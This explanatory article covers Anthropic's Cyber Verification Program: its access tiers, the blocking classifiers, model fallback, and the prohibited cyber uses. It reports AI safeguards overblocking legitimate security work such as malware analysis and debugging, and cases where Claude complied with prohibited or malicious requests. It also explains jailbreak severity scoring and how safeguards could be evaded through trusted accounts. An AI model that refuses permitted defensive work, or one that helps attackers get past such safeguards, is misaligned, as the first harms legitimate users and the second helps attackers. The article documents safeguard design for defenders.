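# Reduced cyber safeguards on Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 for vetted security teams

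## What Anthropic changed in October 2026

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, opened an enlarged version of its Cyber Verification Program (CVP). People who do computer security work apply by proving who they are and describing what they do. In return, Anthropic loosens the automatic checks that otherwise stop Claude from helping with much of that work. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic's announcement that day, lists three covered models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and promises to add new ones as they come out. How far the checks loosen depends on the applicant's access tier. Defense Access is for defensive work, and Red Team Access is for organizations that also attack systems with permission. Specialized Access, which has the fewest blocks, is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids.

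Anthropic calls the checks "blocking classifiers". These are separate programs that read a model's inputs or outputs and stop the response if the exchange looks like forbidden work. On the models that anyone can use, Anthropic sets them cautiously enough to "block most cyber work", including some that is harmless. These mistaken blocks are usually called false positives.

### Why the same request can come from either side

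Anthropic blocks security work because the work is dual use, meaning it serves both defense and attack, and unblocks it for some people for the same reason.

Suppose a hospital's staff log in from home through a server, and somebody notices that the login page mishandles very long passwords. This may be a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use, or it may be harmless because another part of the system catches the bad input. The hospital's security team wants to know which, because they should take the server down tonight if the flaw is real and can wait for the next routine update if it isn't. An intruder wants to know too. The surest way for either of them to find out is to write an exploit, which is code or a sequence of steps that makes use of the vulnerability, and see whether it works. Both could therefore send an AI model the same request, word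 for word, although a working exploit would give the team proof of the flaw and the intruder a way in.

The hospital's question is an example of triage and validation, which means sorting reported vulnerabilities by urgency and confirming that they are real. Other defensive work resembles attack even more closely. In penetration testing, a tester breaks into a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points. Red teaming also needs the owner's permission, but it rehearses a real attack, often against the people who monitor the system as well as the system itself. Penetration testers can't do much of their job without working exploits, so a model that refuses to help write them is of limited use even to honest testers.

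The wording of a request may not show whether it comes from a defender or an intruder, so the CVP relies on facts about the person asking. ArmorCode, a security company that joined the earlier version of the program, is an example of the kind of applicant Anthropic had in mind. Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, reported that the company would use its access to examine whether flaws are exploitable, which is the same question the hospital had.

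### Four model names, three models

Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are generally available, so any customer can use them with the standard cyber safeguards in place. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to users it has vetted.

However, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published at their release on 1 September, calls them two configurations with identical weights. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Mythos is therefore better at hacking than Fable only because of what the surrounding safeguards let through.

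The system card is less clear about how much protection remains on Mythos 5.1. Its summary says the model has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, but a passage on testing methods says it has none. Most likely, the summary describes the model customers get, which still has safeguards, and the testing passage describes the version Anthropic used to measure raw ability. Anthropic's help article for the program, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), supports this reading. It lists activities prohibited in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and warns approved users that they may still run into blocks on work their tier allows.

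Anthropic renames the Fable model Mythos when it loosens the model's safeguards, but Opus and Sonnet keep their names. This is presumably why the CVP's list of covered models doesn't include a Fable model.

| Model | Who can use it | Under the CVP |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Any customer | Same name, fewer cyber blocks |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Any customer | Same name, fewer cyber blocks |
| Fable 5.1 | Any customer | Not listed; approved teams use Mythos 5.1 |
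| Mythos 5.1 | Vetted users only | Fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic also relaxes Mythos's safeguards separately for each subject. Biologists apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic says the CVP does not change the biology safeguards. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic promised access through the CVP "in the near future", and it provided that access five weeks later with the October announcement.

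### From two schemes to one

The expanded program replaced two schemes that Anthropic had run since about April 2026, each for particular models.

The better known was Project Glasswing. On 7 April, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that Anthropic was letting selected firms use an unreleased Mythos model so they could prepare their defenses. The model was Claude Mythos Preview, and roughly 50 partners had it at the start. Anthropic later explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the purpose was to give organizations that secure the world's most critical software some time to find and fix flaws before models of similar strength became generally available or reached attackers.

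The other scheme, the original CVP, served a wider range of security teams but offered them less. It gave all members the same level of reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models, and it did not include Mythos. According to Anthropic, by the end it covered Opus 5, 4.8 and 4.7 and Sonnet 5.

Anthropic first expanded Glasswing. On 2 June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries were joining, which brought the total to around 200. Many came from industries barely represented in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. But it also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and that it expected many other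 AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Admitting partners by the hundred would not reach that many defenders in that time. Anthropic said it intended to scale up the CVP, which would give many more organizations Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks.

Anthropic first split one model into public and restricted versions the following week. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic announced Fable 5 for the general public on 9 June, with protections that passed some risky cybersecurity and biology questions to the older Opus 4.8. It released the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, at first through Glasswing. Axios saw this as a strategy common to the leading AI companies, since OpenAI had its own trusted-access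 program, and noted that these companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

On 12 June the White House issued a directive to bar foreign nationals from using the two new models, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations with the government's approval, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The effects seem to have lasted, as eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) still described Mythos 5.1 at the start of September as limited to certain US organizations, a much narrower group than the international one Anthropic had announced in June.

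On 21 August Anthropic set out a plan to widen the CVP that still treated the models differently. Anthropic wrote that members would get broader dual-use help on Opus and Sonnet within weeks, with Mythos-class access to follow. Its examples for Mythos, triage and validation, were defensive. The change on 6 October was simpler and went further than the plan. Anthropic merged both schemes into one program, as Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported, and included Opus, Sonnet and Mythos in every tier at once.

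Existing members didn't have to apply again. Anthropic said in the October version of its help article, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), that Glasswing members would move to Specialized Access without new approval for current models. Members of the old CVP would move to whichever new tier suited them. Both groups could keep using their older models on the old terms.

The merger mattered more for newcomers. Before October, a security team could use a Mythos model directly only if Anthropic had selected its organization as unusually important. Now a freelance researcher with a paid Claude subscription can apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.1. The researcher gets the same model as a former Glasswing member, but with many more blocks.

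In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again one model under two names. Security teams can now apply through the program for Mythos 5.2 as well as the three models announced in October.

### The tier sets the blocks, whichever model a team uses

Until October 2026, the scheme a team belonged to determined both which models it could use and how many blocks it encountered, so restrictions roughly followed the model, with Mythos the least restrained and Sonnet the most. Anthropic now sorts permitted work by tier alone: "CVP adjusts the safeguards on these models based on your tier." A team with Defense Access has the same permissions on Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. To develop exploits, even on Mythos, it needs Red Team Access, which also applies to Sonnet.

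Anthropic reports no difference in what the models may do within the program, only practical differences. For example, customers who use Claude through an outside cloud provider wait about five business days for Mythos after they are approved.

Models with the same permissions may still block requests at different rates, though. Anthropic has tuned its safeguards for ordinary users model by model. In September, it acknowledged that Fable 5.1's checks were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, and said it wanted a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was more capable at hacking. That comparison covers only the public versions, and an older Opus, but a Defense Access team could still meet more mistaken blocks on one model than on another. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives test results by tier only for Opus 5.5, so it can't show whether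 the rates differ between models.

Opus 5.5 is better at hacking than Mythos 5.1 by Anthropic's account, although only Opus 5.5 is on general sale. In October the company called Opus 5.5 "our most capable cyber model yet". On CyScenarioBench, a hacking benchmark, Anthropic reports 67.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards and 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. On a second test, CVE Rediscovery, the figures are 81.3% and 78.3%. Mythos 5.2 has since surpassed both models, with 76.3% on CyScenarioBench and 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery.

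So when the program opened, its most capable hacking model was Opus 5.5, which any customer could already use with the blocks on. By these scores, a team gained at least as much from having those blocks removed as from being admitted to Mythos 5.1, though the new Mythos admissions drew much of the attention. Attackers can open an account too, so for Opus 5.5 Anthropic has to rely on the safeguards rather than on restricting access to the model.

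## How the cyber safeguards work for ordinary users

Customers outside the Cyber Verification Program can still use Claude for much security work. In its current help article, Anthropic lists reviewing code, patching known issues and triaging security alerts as jobs that need no approval. The safeguards apply when a request looks like part of an attack. Some act within seconds, and others after the conversation ends.

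### The layers, and the one the program loosens

When Fable 5 returned to general sale after the June suspension, Anthropic described the layers in a post on the model's safeguards.

Anthropic first trains Claude to decline harmful requests, so the model itself may respond with a refusal. Blocking classifiers, which are separate from the model, can stop an exchange that the model would have continued. Anthropic also does what it calls offline monitoring, searching stored conversations for misuse that got past both layers. Finally, it controls access, which includes reserving a model for vetted users and acting against accounts that break the rules. CVP members, for example, can lose some or all of their access at any time.

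As far as Anthropic has disclosed, the CVP loosens only the classifiers. In the October announcement, Anthropic offers members "reduced blocking classifiers". Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so a change in training can't explain the difference between them. The model itself may still refuse requests from approved users. Monitoring isn't reduced, since members normally have to let Anthropic store their data.

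Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards applied to customers' requests, to see how much the model's training achieves on its own. The model ran as an agent, using software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. According to the Opus 5.5 system card of 22 September, it helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Opus 5.5 is therefore more willing than its predecessors to help both legitimate and malicious users, and telling them apart depends more on the classifiers. When the CVP removes some of those classifiers for an approved team, preventing misuse depends more on the vetting and on later review, because the model's own refusals are a fairly weak safeguard.

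### One request, step by step

In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German blogger van de Meer (2026) described running into a classifier on 26 September. Van de Meer, who finds and reports security flaws as a sideline, was using Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when a response stopped partway through.

According to Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers check every request and everything the model reads along with it. That includes files, web search results, Claude's memory of earlier conversations, and material from connectors, which link Claude to outside services. A user can therefore set off a classifier with text that somebody else wrote.

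Van de Meer, who was not trying to attack anything, suspected that this had happened. In the blog post's example, Van de Meer hit the block several times while tracking down a bug in the part of the FreeBSD operating system that loads shared code when a program starts. Exploit writers also study crashes at this level, because a program that mishandles its memory can sometimes be made to run an attacker's code. The material in such a debugging session could therefore easily resemble theirs.

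A classifier can fire before the model starts writing or partway through an answer. In Claude Code, van de Meer first saw a line saying that the safeguards had stopped the response and that the session would continue once. A longer notice labeled "cyber" followed. It said that Opus 5.5's stronger safeguards "can sometimes flag non-cybersecurity work" and that Opus 4.8 was now answering.

Anthropic calls this switch a fallback. Claude runs the same request again on a less capable model, in the same conversation, and labels the answer with that model's name. The weaker model stays selected until the user changes it. Switching back often doesn't help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message first. Opus 4.8 also has safeguards and may block the request too.

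Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses and they choose what to do. It is off by default on the API, which developers use to connect their own software to Claude. Until a developer sets up a fallback, a flagged request returns the usual success code and a field giving the reason the model stopped. Software that ignores this field could mistake a block for a finished answer.

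When a biology classifier fires on Opus 5.5, Opus 5 takes over, but a flagged cyber request goes to the older Opus 4.8, probably because Opus 5 is already good at writing exploits. *It was in the system card*, by onyxdigital, quotes results from a test that Anthropic built with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Each model had 250 attempts to turn known kinds of Firefox crash into working exploits.

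| Model | Working exploits in 250 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 22 | 8.8% |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 88.4% |

An attacker moved to Opus 5 would still have a model that succeeded about half the time in this test, while Opus 4.8 succeeded less than a tenth of the time. Somebody like van de Meer, who wanted help with a bug, loses much less in the switch to Opus 4.8 because it is still good at programming. The fallback therefore limits attackers most, which makes it gentler than an outright refusal for users flagged by mistake.

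Sonnet 5.5 works the same way. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5*, reported that higher-risk cyber requests to the model visibly fall back to Sonnet 5.

Van de Meer applied to the CVP the same day and was approved in September, but approval couldn't remove the block that had prompted the application. The program did not yet include Opus 5.5, and according to the help article, members who wanted fewer cyber restrictions should use Opus 5. Until the October expansion, two weeks after the release of Opus 5.5, security teams had to choose between Anthropic's newest Opus model with all its blocks and an older one with fewer.

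### What Anthropic means to block

Until October, Anthropic sorted the work it blocked on Opus and Sonnet into two categories, described in its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. "Prohibited use" meant activities with almost no legitimate purpose, such as writing ransomware or copying out data in bulk. "High-risk dual use" meant activities that defenders also need, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools. The classifiers blocked both by default, and CVP approval unlocked only the dual-use work. Fintable (2026) published an approval email from early September, which states that ransomware development would stay blocked whatever the recipient's status in the program.

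The post on Fable 5 contains a more detailed scheme, with two further categories for less dangerous work.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, denial of service, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, moving from one breached machine to the next, finding flaws that other models can't | Block it until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
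| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow it; any block is probably a false positive |

Prohibited uses overlap with legitimate defensive work more than the older help article suggests. Anthropic says in the Fable 5 post that defenders regularly do some of the things on the prohibited list, including evading defenses and extracting data. For example, a red team may have to get past antivirus software because a real attacker would. Anthropic still prohibits these activities because it judges that they help attackers far more than defenders and are often used in real attacks. It says it may add items to the list or remove them.

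Anthropic holds that legitimate and harmful high-risk dual use differ in who is doing the work and what authorization they have, which vetting can check but a classifier can't. This is why approval could unlock this category but not the one that includes ransomware. Knowing that an applicant is a penetration tester with a contract removes Anthropic's main objection to helping with an exploit. It objects to ransomware because the harm is too great and the defensive benefit too small, whoever the applicant is.

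Finding vulnerabilities is the hardest activity to classify, because defenders have to do it all the time and it is also the first step of many attacks. On Fable 5, Anthropic tried to block what it calls "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. On Opus 5, the rule depends on the form of the software. SecurityWeek reported that Opus 5 may look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but may not scan binaries, the compiled files that computers run. Penetration testing and exploit generation are also blocked.

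Whether a user has a program's source code or only its binary is a rough clue to who is asking. Companies usually have the source code of their own products, while an outsider who wants to attack a commercial product often has only the binary. The clue fails for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and the blogger thezvi remarked in *Claude Opus 5* that the rule favors companies that release only compiled binaries. The rule also works against some defenders, such as a hospital that wants to check a supplier's software before installing it but has only the binary.

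Anthropic expected Opus 5's safeguards to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, according to SecurityWeek. thezvi reports that the rate at which safety classifiers fired on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% with Fable 5 to 5% with Opus 5.

### The wider margin on Opus 5.5

The cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 apply the same policy as those on Opus 5, according to its system card. Users can still ask the model to search source code, and exploits and binaries are still off limits. But Anthropic enforces the policy more cautiously on Opus 5.5, with a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" while it works on reducing false positives.

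The policy defines which work the classifiers should block, and the safety margin sets how clearly harmless a request must look before they allow it. The margin helps against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model or its safeguards allow what they should block. A common jailbreak method is to disguise a forbidden request as a permitted one, so classifiers catch more of these if they also block requests that fall just on the permitted side of the line. This also blocks more honest users whose work is near the line. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff knowingly, and in the Fable 5 post it described the margin as including many harmless uses that it would prefer to allow.

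Anthropic found the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 about as robust as those on Fable 5.1, and it found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. Critical is presumably the top level of a five-level scale that Anthropic had proposed in the Fable 5 post, where each level is several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four scores:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
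- how many different attack tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The first score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have counted as severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

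The result for Opus 5.5 is reassuring about the worst case, a technique that enables many kinds of expert-level attack and that others could easily copy. It is much less informative about narrower jailbreaks. A trick that works on a single task gets a low score for breadth on the scale, but it may be enough for someone who needs one exploit for one target.

Anthropic said it widened the margin because of Opus 5.5's capabilities. The model meets or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the system card, although Anthropic saw no sign that it can develop novel offensive capabilities. Anthropic wrote the policy for Opus 5, which was far behind the restricted model at the time, as the Firefox results show. The same policy now covers Opus 5.5, which does not trail Mythos 5.1, and the wider margin partly makes up for that.

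This weakens the case for treating Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 differently. If hacking ability were the reason to reserve a model for vetted users, Anthropic would have had to reserve Opus 5.5 too. A serious jailbreak of Opus 5.5 could allow as much damage as a misused Mythos 5.1 account. It also makes sense for the CVP to grant the same permissions on both, since a team could use Opus for anything a stricter rule blocked on Mythos.

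The Fable 5 rule on finding vulnerabilities has a problem here too. Anthropic defined the forbidden, "high-uplift" flaws as those that other widely available models can't find. Opus 5.5 is now widely available, any customer may use it to search source code, and it is at least as good at hacking as the latest Mythos model was at the time. By that definition, few flaws in source code would still count as high-uplift. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model also costs 40% less to run than Opus 5, so these searches are now cheaper as well as better. That helps defenders, but also attackers looking for flaws in open-source software.

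The blocks are likely to reach more customers as ordinary models improve. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks and described the model's gains as a byproduct of broader improvements. If hacking skill comes with general skill, Anthropic can't keep it out of its cheaper models just by not training for it. Anthropic first tried the automatic blocks on Opus 4.7 in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. By late September it had extended them to Sonnet 5.5, which costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5. Constantin attributes the extension to Sonnet 5.5's cyber abilities, which Anthropic rates as comparable to those of Opus 5.

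### Complaints about overblocking

Security workers began complaining soon after the first blocks appeared. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes an early version of the block in Claude Code, which was blunter than the later fallback. Helton got an error message that said the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy, linked to the CVP application form, and suggested switching manually to an older Sonnet model. Helton applied and was approved for dual-use work a few days later.

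In another case, Claude Code declined to help analyze malware. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) had a sample of the Shai-Hulud worm, a self-spreading program that searches infected computers for, among other things, the folder where Claude Code keeps its files. AppSec Santa asked Claude Code to explain how the worm's install script finds and encodes login tokens and where it sends them, and got a policy block. An analyst needs those details to work out what a victim has lost, but they would also help someone build a similar worm.

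Some people could not use the official remedy, the CVP. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a developer of security software wrote that Opus 4.8 had become practically unusable there because most prompts were blocked. The developer had tried to apply to the CVP, but Anthropic replied that Cursor's users must go through Cursor, which had no way to do this yet. Someone replying in the thread promised one, starting with enterprise teams.

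These accounts all come from people with a grievance, and people whose work goes smoothly have little reason to write about it. The accounts show that the classifiers stop legitimate work, but not how often. All three also predate Opus 5.5. Van de Meer's account is from the Opus 5.5 period, but it is not very critical. Van de Meer calls the restriction absolutely right and says its absence would have been more worrying.

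Anthropic's billing rules are better evidence of a general problem with false positives. Opus 5.5 has classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology, the development of advanced AI models, and distillation, which here means attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. If a classifier stops a request before the model has produced any output, Anthropic charges for the request in every subject except cybersecurity. It says it charges for the other three because they have the lowest false positive rates. By Anthropic's account, the cyber classifiers therefore have a higher false positive rate than the others, though the billing rules don't give a figure.

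The October program also suggests that the classifiers blocked legitimate defensive work by mistake. Its lowest tier, Defense Access, covers security operations, incident response and malware analysis. The Fable 5 post had put very similar work in the benign category, which the classifiers were never supposed to block. Anthropic may have changed its mind about some of this work, but it's more likely that mistaken blocks were frequent enough for defenders to need approval. If so, the lowest tier partly offers relief from false positives, which adds much less risk than permission to write exploits.

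Anthropic acknowledges that it blocks legitimate work. It calls the wider margin on Opus 5.5 temporary, and its October announcement says it is still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding. Ordinary users can report a mistaken block through a feedback button. CVP members have a separate form, and according to the email that Fintable published, a team will review the specific block. In the older help article, Anthropic wrote that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and offered them an appeal.

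Anthropic is also starting to tune the classifiers using what it calls "a range of account trust signals", which it doesn't list. Two ordinary customers who send the same request could get different results, even though neither has applied to the CVP. That might spare long-standing customers some false positives, but it would also give attackers a reason to take over established accounts instead of opening new ones.

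## What each access tier allows and what stays blocked

Anthropic defines each of the program's three tiers by the kinds of work it covers. The classifiers should let through requests for that work and can still block other requests.

The tiers build on one another. In *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, Pogorelec (2026) wrote that Red Team Access adds attack work to the defensive tasks of Defense Access. The table follows Anthropic's current help article.

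| Tier | Work it permits | Whom it is for | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, triage and validation of vulnerabilities | Security teams, critical infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters, individual researchers | Organizations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Also authorized penetration testing, red teaming, adversary emulation, offensive tool development and exploit development | Penetration testing firms and in-house red teams | Organizations only |
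| Specialized Access | Also authorized testing of critical infrastructure and research into the highest-severity techniques | Teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers | Organizations only |

Incident response means investigating a break-in and stopping it. Detection engineering means writing the rules that raise an alarm when an attack begins. In adversary emulation, a red team copies the known habits of a particular group of attackers. Bug bounty hunters look for flaws in companies' products and report them for a reward.

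### Where one tier ends and the next begins

Defense Access covers work on attacks and flaws that already exist. An analyst starts with an alarm, captured malware or a reported vulnerability and tries to understand it. Red Team Access also covers building tools that break into systems.

Anthropic doesn't list searching for new vulnerabilities under any tier, although many applicants do it for a living. It's therefore unclear whether members may search compiled software for them, which ordinary users of Opus 5.5 can't do. Defense Access probably allows it, since Anthropic offers that tier to bug bounty hunters, who often don't have the source code of the products they examine.

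Whether work needs Specialized Access depends mostly on the target. Pogorelec's list of high-risk systems includes telecom networks and government administrative networks as well as those in the table. Disrupting any of them could affect people's lives or financial markets. A penetration test of a bank's staff email would therefore need Red Team Access, while a test of the system that moves money between banks would need Specialized Access.

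"Research into the highest-severity techniques" doesn't fit this pattern because the phrase includes no target, and Anthropic doesn't explain which techniques it means. Applicants for Specialized Access must describe what they can't do with Red Team Access. A team may therefore discover this limit only when a classifier blocks its work.

One company can hold several tiers. Anthropic advises giving Defense Access to most security staff and to developers whose work involves security, Red Team Access to testers, and Specialized Access to the few people whose work is still blocked. It advises against giving any of these tiers to anyone else. At a large bank, an employee who investigates break-ins could therefore get different answers from the same model than a colleague who simulates them.

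By default, every tier covers only work on the member's own code, products and infrastructure. Red Team Access is meant for penetration testing firms, but most of their work is on other people's systems, so they need a second approval, for what Anthropic calls external use, before using their access for clients. The usual arrangement is a managed service, in which the firm's own staff use Claude and the client receives only finished work, such as a report or corrected code.

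Anthropic did not accept applications for products when it opened the program. It now accepts them for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, and it limits these products to Defense Access. It doesn't yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts. If it did, one approved company could pass its reduced safeguards on to thousands of people Anthropic had never checked.

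### One flaw at every level

Suppose a company maintains a code library that other programs use to read a certain type of document. A customer reports that a damaged file crashes the library.

A developer can ask Claude to find and correct faulty lines of code without approval, because Anthropic lets every user patch known issues. A classifier might still block the request by mistake.

The company publishes the fix, but several hundred of its own servers still run the old version, and updating them all tonight would interrupt its business. Defense Access covers validation, so the security team can use it to check whether the flaw endangers those servers or whether some other protection stops the damaged files first.

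The company's red team then asks how far an intruder could get by sending such a file to an employee. Testing this requires Red Team Access, a working exploit, and advance approval from someone with authority over the servers. The company can authorize tests only of its own systems, so the testers may not try the exploit on a customer who uses the same library.

An electricity company also uses the library in its control room software. A specialist team wants to find out whether the flaw could be used to reach the systems that switch power on and off. The exploit might be almost the same as the red team's, but a mistake could black out a town. The specialists need Specialized Access and the electricity company's permission. If they work for an outside firm, they also need Anthropic's approval for client work.

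Finally, a criminal uses the exploit to lock a company's documents and demands money to release them. Anthropic doesn't allow this in any tier. If the criminal had told Claude the plan at the start, even asking it to confirm the flaw would have broken the rules, because Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent.

The biggest technical change in the work came between confirming the flaw and exploiting it. After that, mainly the target, permission and purpose changed. A classifier can sometimes recognize a target, for instance when the files mention power equipment. But the code often doesn't show permission or purpose, so the classifiers might well fail to block an extortionist who had obtained Red Team Access. Extortion would still be banned, but Anthropic would have to enforce the ban by detecting the misuse later.

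### What no tier permits

Anthropic prohibits some activity whatever a member's tier, including:

- mass destruction of data or devices;
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service so that its users can't reach it;
- physical-world damage;
- extortion;
- election interference;
- any request with stated malicious intent.

Denial of service is a method of attack, but most of the other entries describe harms that an attacker could cause in many ways. Extortion, for example, can follow from a stolen password or a sophisticated exploit. Anthropic can therefore allow a red team to use an attacker's methods and still forbid it to cause those harms.

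The list has no exception for authorized tests, so its ban on denial-of-service attacks is stricter than the one that applies to all customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also bans these attacks and tools for them, but it exempts security testing on systems the user owns. A company that attacks its own website before a big sale to see whether it stays up seems to comply with the Usage Policy but break the program's rule. The company could probably still ask for help with ordinary load testing, which sends a site heavy but normal traffic.

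The ban on stated malicious intent won't stop many careful attackers, since they can keep their plans to themselves. It does settle what should happen when someone reveals a harmful purpose while asking for permitted work. It could also cause trouble for red teams, because a tester who emulates a criminal group may write instructions from the criminals' point of view, and a classifier could mistake the role for the tester's own intent.

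Red Team Access also blocks some actions immediately. According to Pogorelec, these are actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as testing high-risk safety systems or deploying ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ransomware attacks are blocked at every tier because they violate the bans on extortion and mass destruction of data, which apply to everybody. Teams with Specialized Access, however, may test some high-risk systems if they have authorization.

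Immediate blocks suit these actions because the harm could happen before anyone at Anthropic read a flagged conversation. The blocks can also fail. In April 2026, Helton reported that Claude still helped with prohibited work after Anthropic had approved the account for the original program.

### What approval doesn't change

The Usage Policy applies in full to every member. It forbids looking for or exploiting vulnerabilities in a system without the owner's authorization, so testers with Red Team Access still need permission from the owner of each system they test.

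The computer systems section of Anthropic's policy exempts lawful security research on systems that the user owns or operates, whose owner has agreed to the research, or that fall within a bug bounty program or a published policy for reporting flaws. Phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files, also appears in a separate section on fraud that has no such exemption. Red teams commonly rehearse phishing attacks on a client's staff. Anthropic permits red teaming, so it presumably doesn't regard a rehearsal ordered by the employer as fraud, but it hasn't said so explicitly.

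Anthropic reserves the right to adapt its restrictions in contracts with some government customers to fit their legal powers and public mission, if it judges the safeguards adequate. The program does not offer ordinary members this flexibility.

Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so the classifiers for biology and other fields can still interfere with a security team's work. Suppose a biotechnology company investigates a break-in and gives Claude a folder of stolen research files only to find out what the intruder took. Even with Defense Access, the files could trigger the biology classifier.

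Anthropic warns that members may still encounter classifier blocks and refusals by the model itself, even on cyber work their tier allows. Moving to a higher tier might remove a block, but not necessarily a refusal. Under the Usage Policy, "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation".

Sometimes a request is blocked because the user still has the ordinary safeguards, even though their employer has been approved. Access turns on automatically for Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, but on most other products an administrator has to assign it to particular staff or projects.

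### Validating a flaw or developing an exploit

Anthropic assigns validation to Defense Access and exploit development to Red Team Access, but the surest way to validate a flaw is to write an exploit for it. Anthropic hasn't published a rule for distinguishing the two, so the hospital's question about whether long passwords could break its login page might fall under either tier.

The dividing line is probably between crashing a program and gaining control through it. A team can often show that a flaw is real by making a program crash, while an exploit gives whoever runs it some control over the program or the machine. Anthropic and Mozilla also treated these as separate stages in their Firefox test, which began from known crashes. If the classifiers use the same distinction, the hospital could use Defense Access to confirm that a long password crashes the login page, but not to build an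 exploit from that crash.

Who wrote the exploit may also matter. Anthropic says the classifiers may interrupt "exploit validation" for ordinary users, a term that suggests checking an exploit that already exists. If a researcher had published an exploit for the hospital's login software, a team with Defense Access could plausibly ask Claude whether it would work on the hospital's version.

Under either rule, Defense Access can leave triage unfinished. Security teams rank flaws partly by what an attacker could do with them, and a crash alone doesn't show whether a flaw is just a nuisance or could give an intruder control of the whole machine. The hospital could sensibly assume the worst and take a single server down tonight, but a company with thousands of reported flaws can't treat each one as an emergency. It needs to know which crashes are dangerous, and for the hardest ones it may need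 somebody with Red Team Access.

### Analyzing malware or writing it

An analyst with Defense Access can ask what a piece of malware does and where it sends stolen data, which is what AppSec Santa wanted to know about the Shai-Hulud worm. Someone who used the answers to build a similar worm would still have to write the code themselves.

Detection engineers sometimes have to write malware-like code to test their rules. The easiest way to check that a rule catches a worm, for example, is to run something that behaves like the worm. A harmless imitation that only leaves the same files behind should count as defensive work, but a copy that really spreads or steals passwords would be an offensive tool, and developing one requires Red Team Access.

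Red teams, in effect, write some malware. They need programs that control a computer remotely without being noticed, and criminals use very similar ones. The Usage Policy forbids creating malware, but its exemption for security research also covers developing tools with the system owner's authorization, so the same program can be permitted or forbidden depending on whether the owner authorized it.

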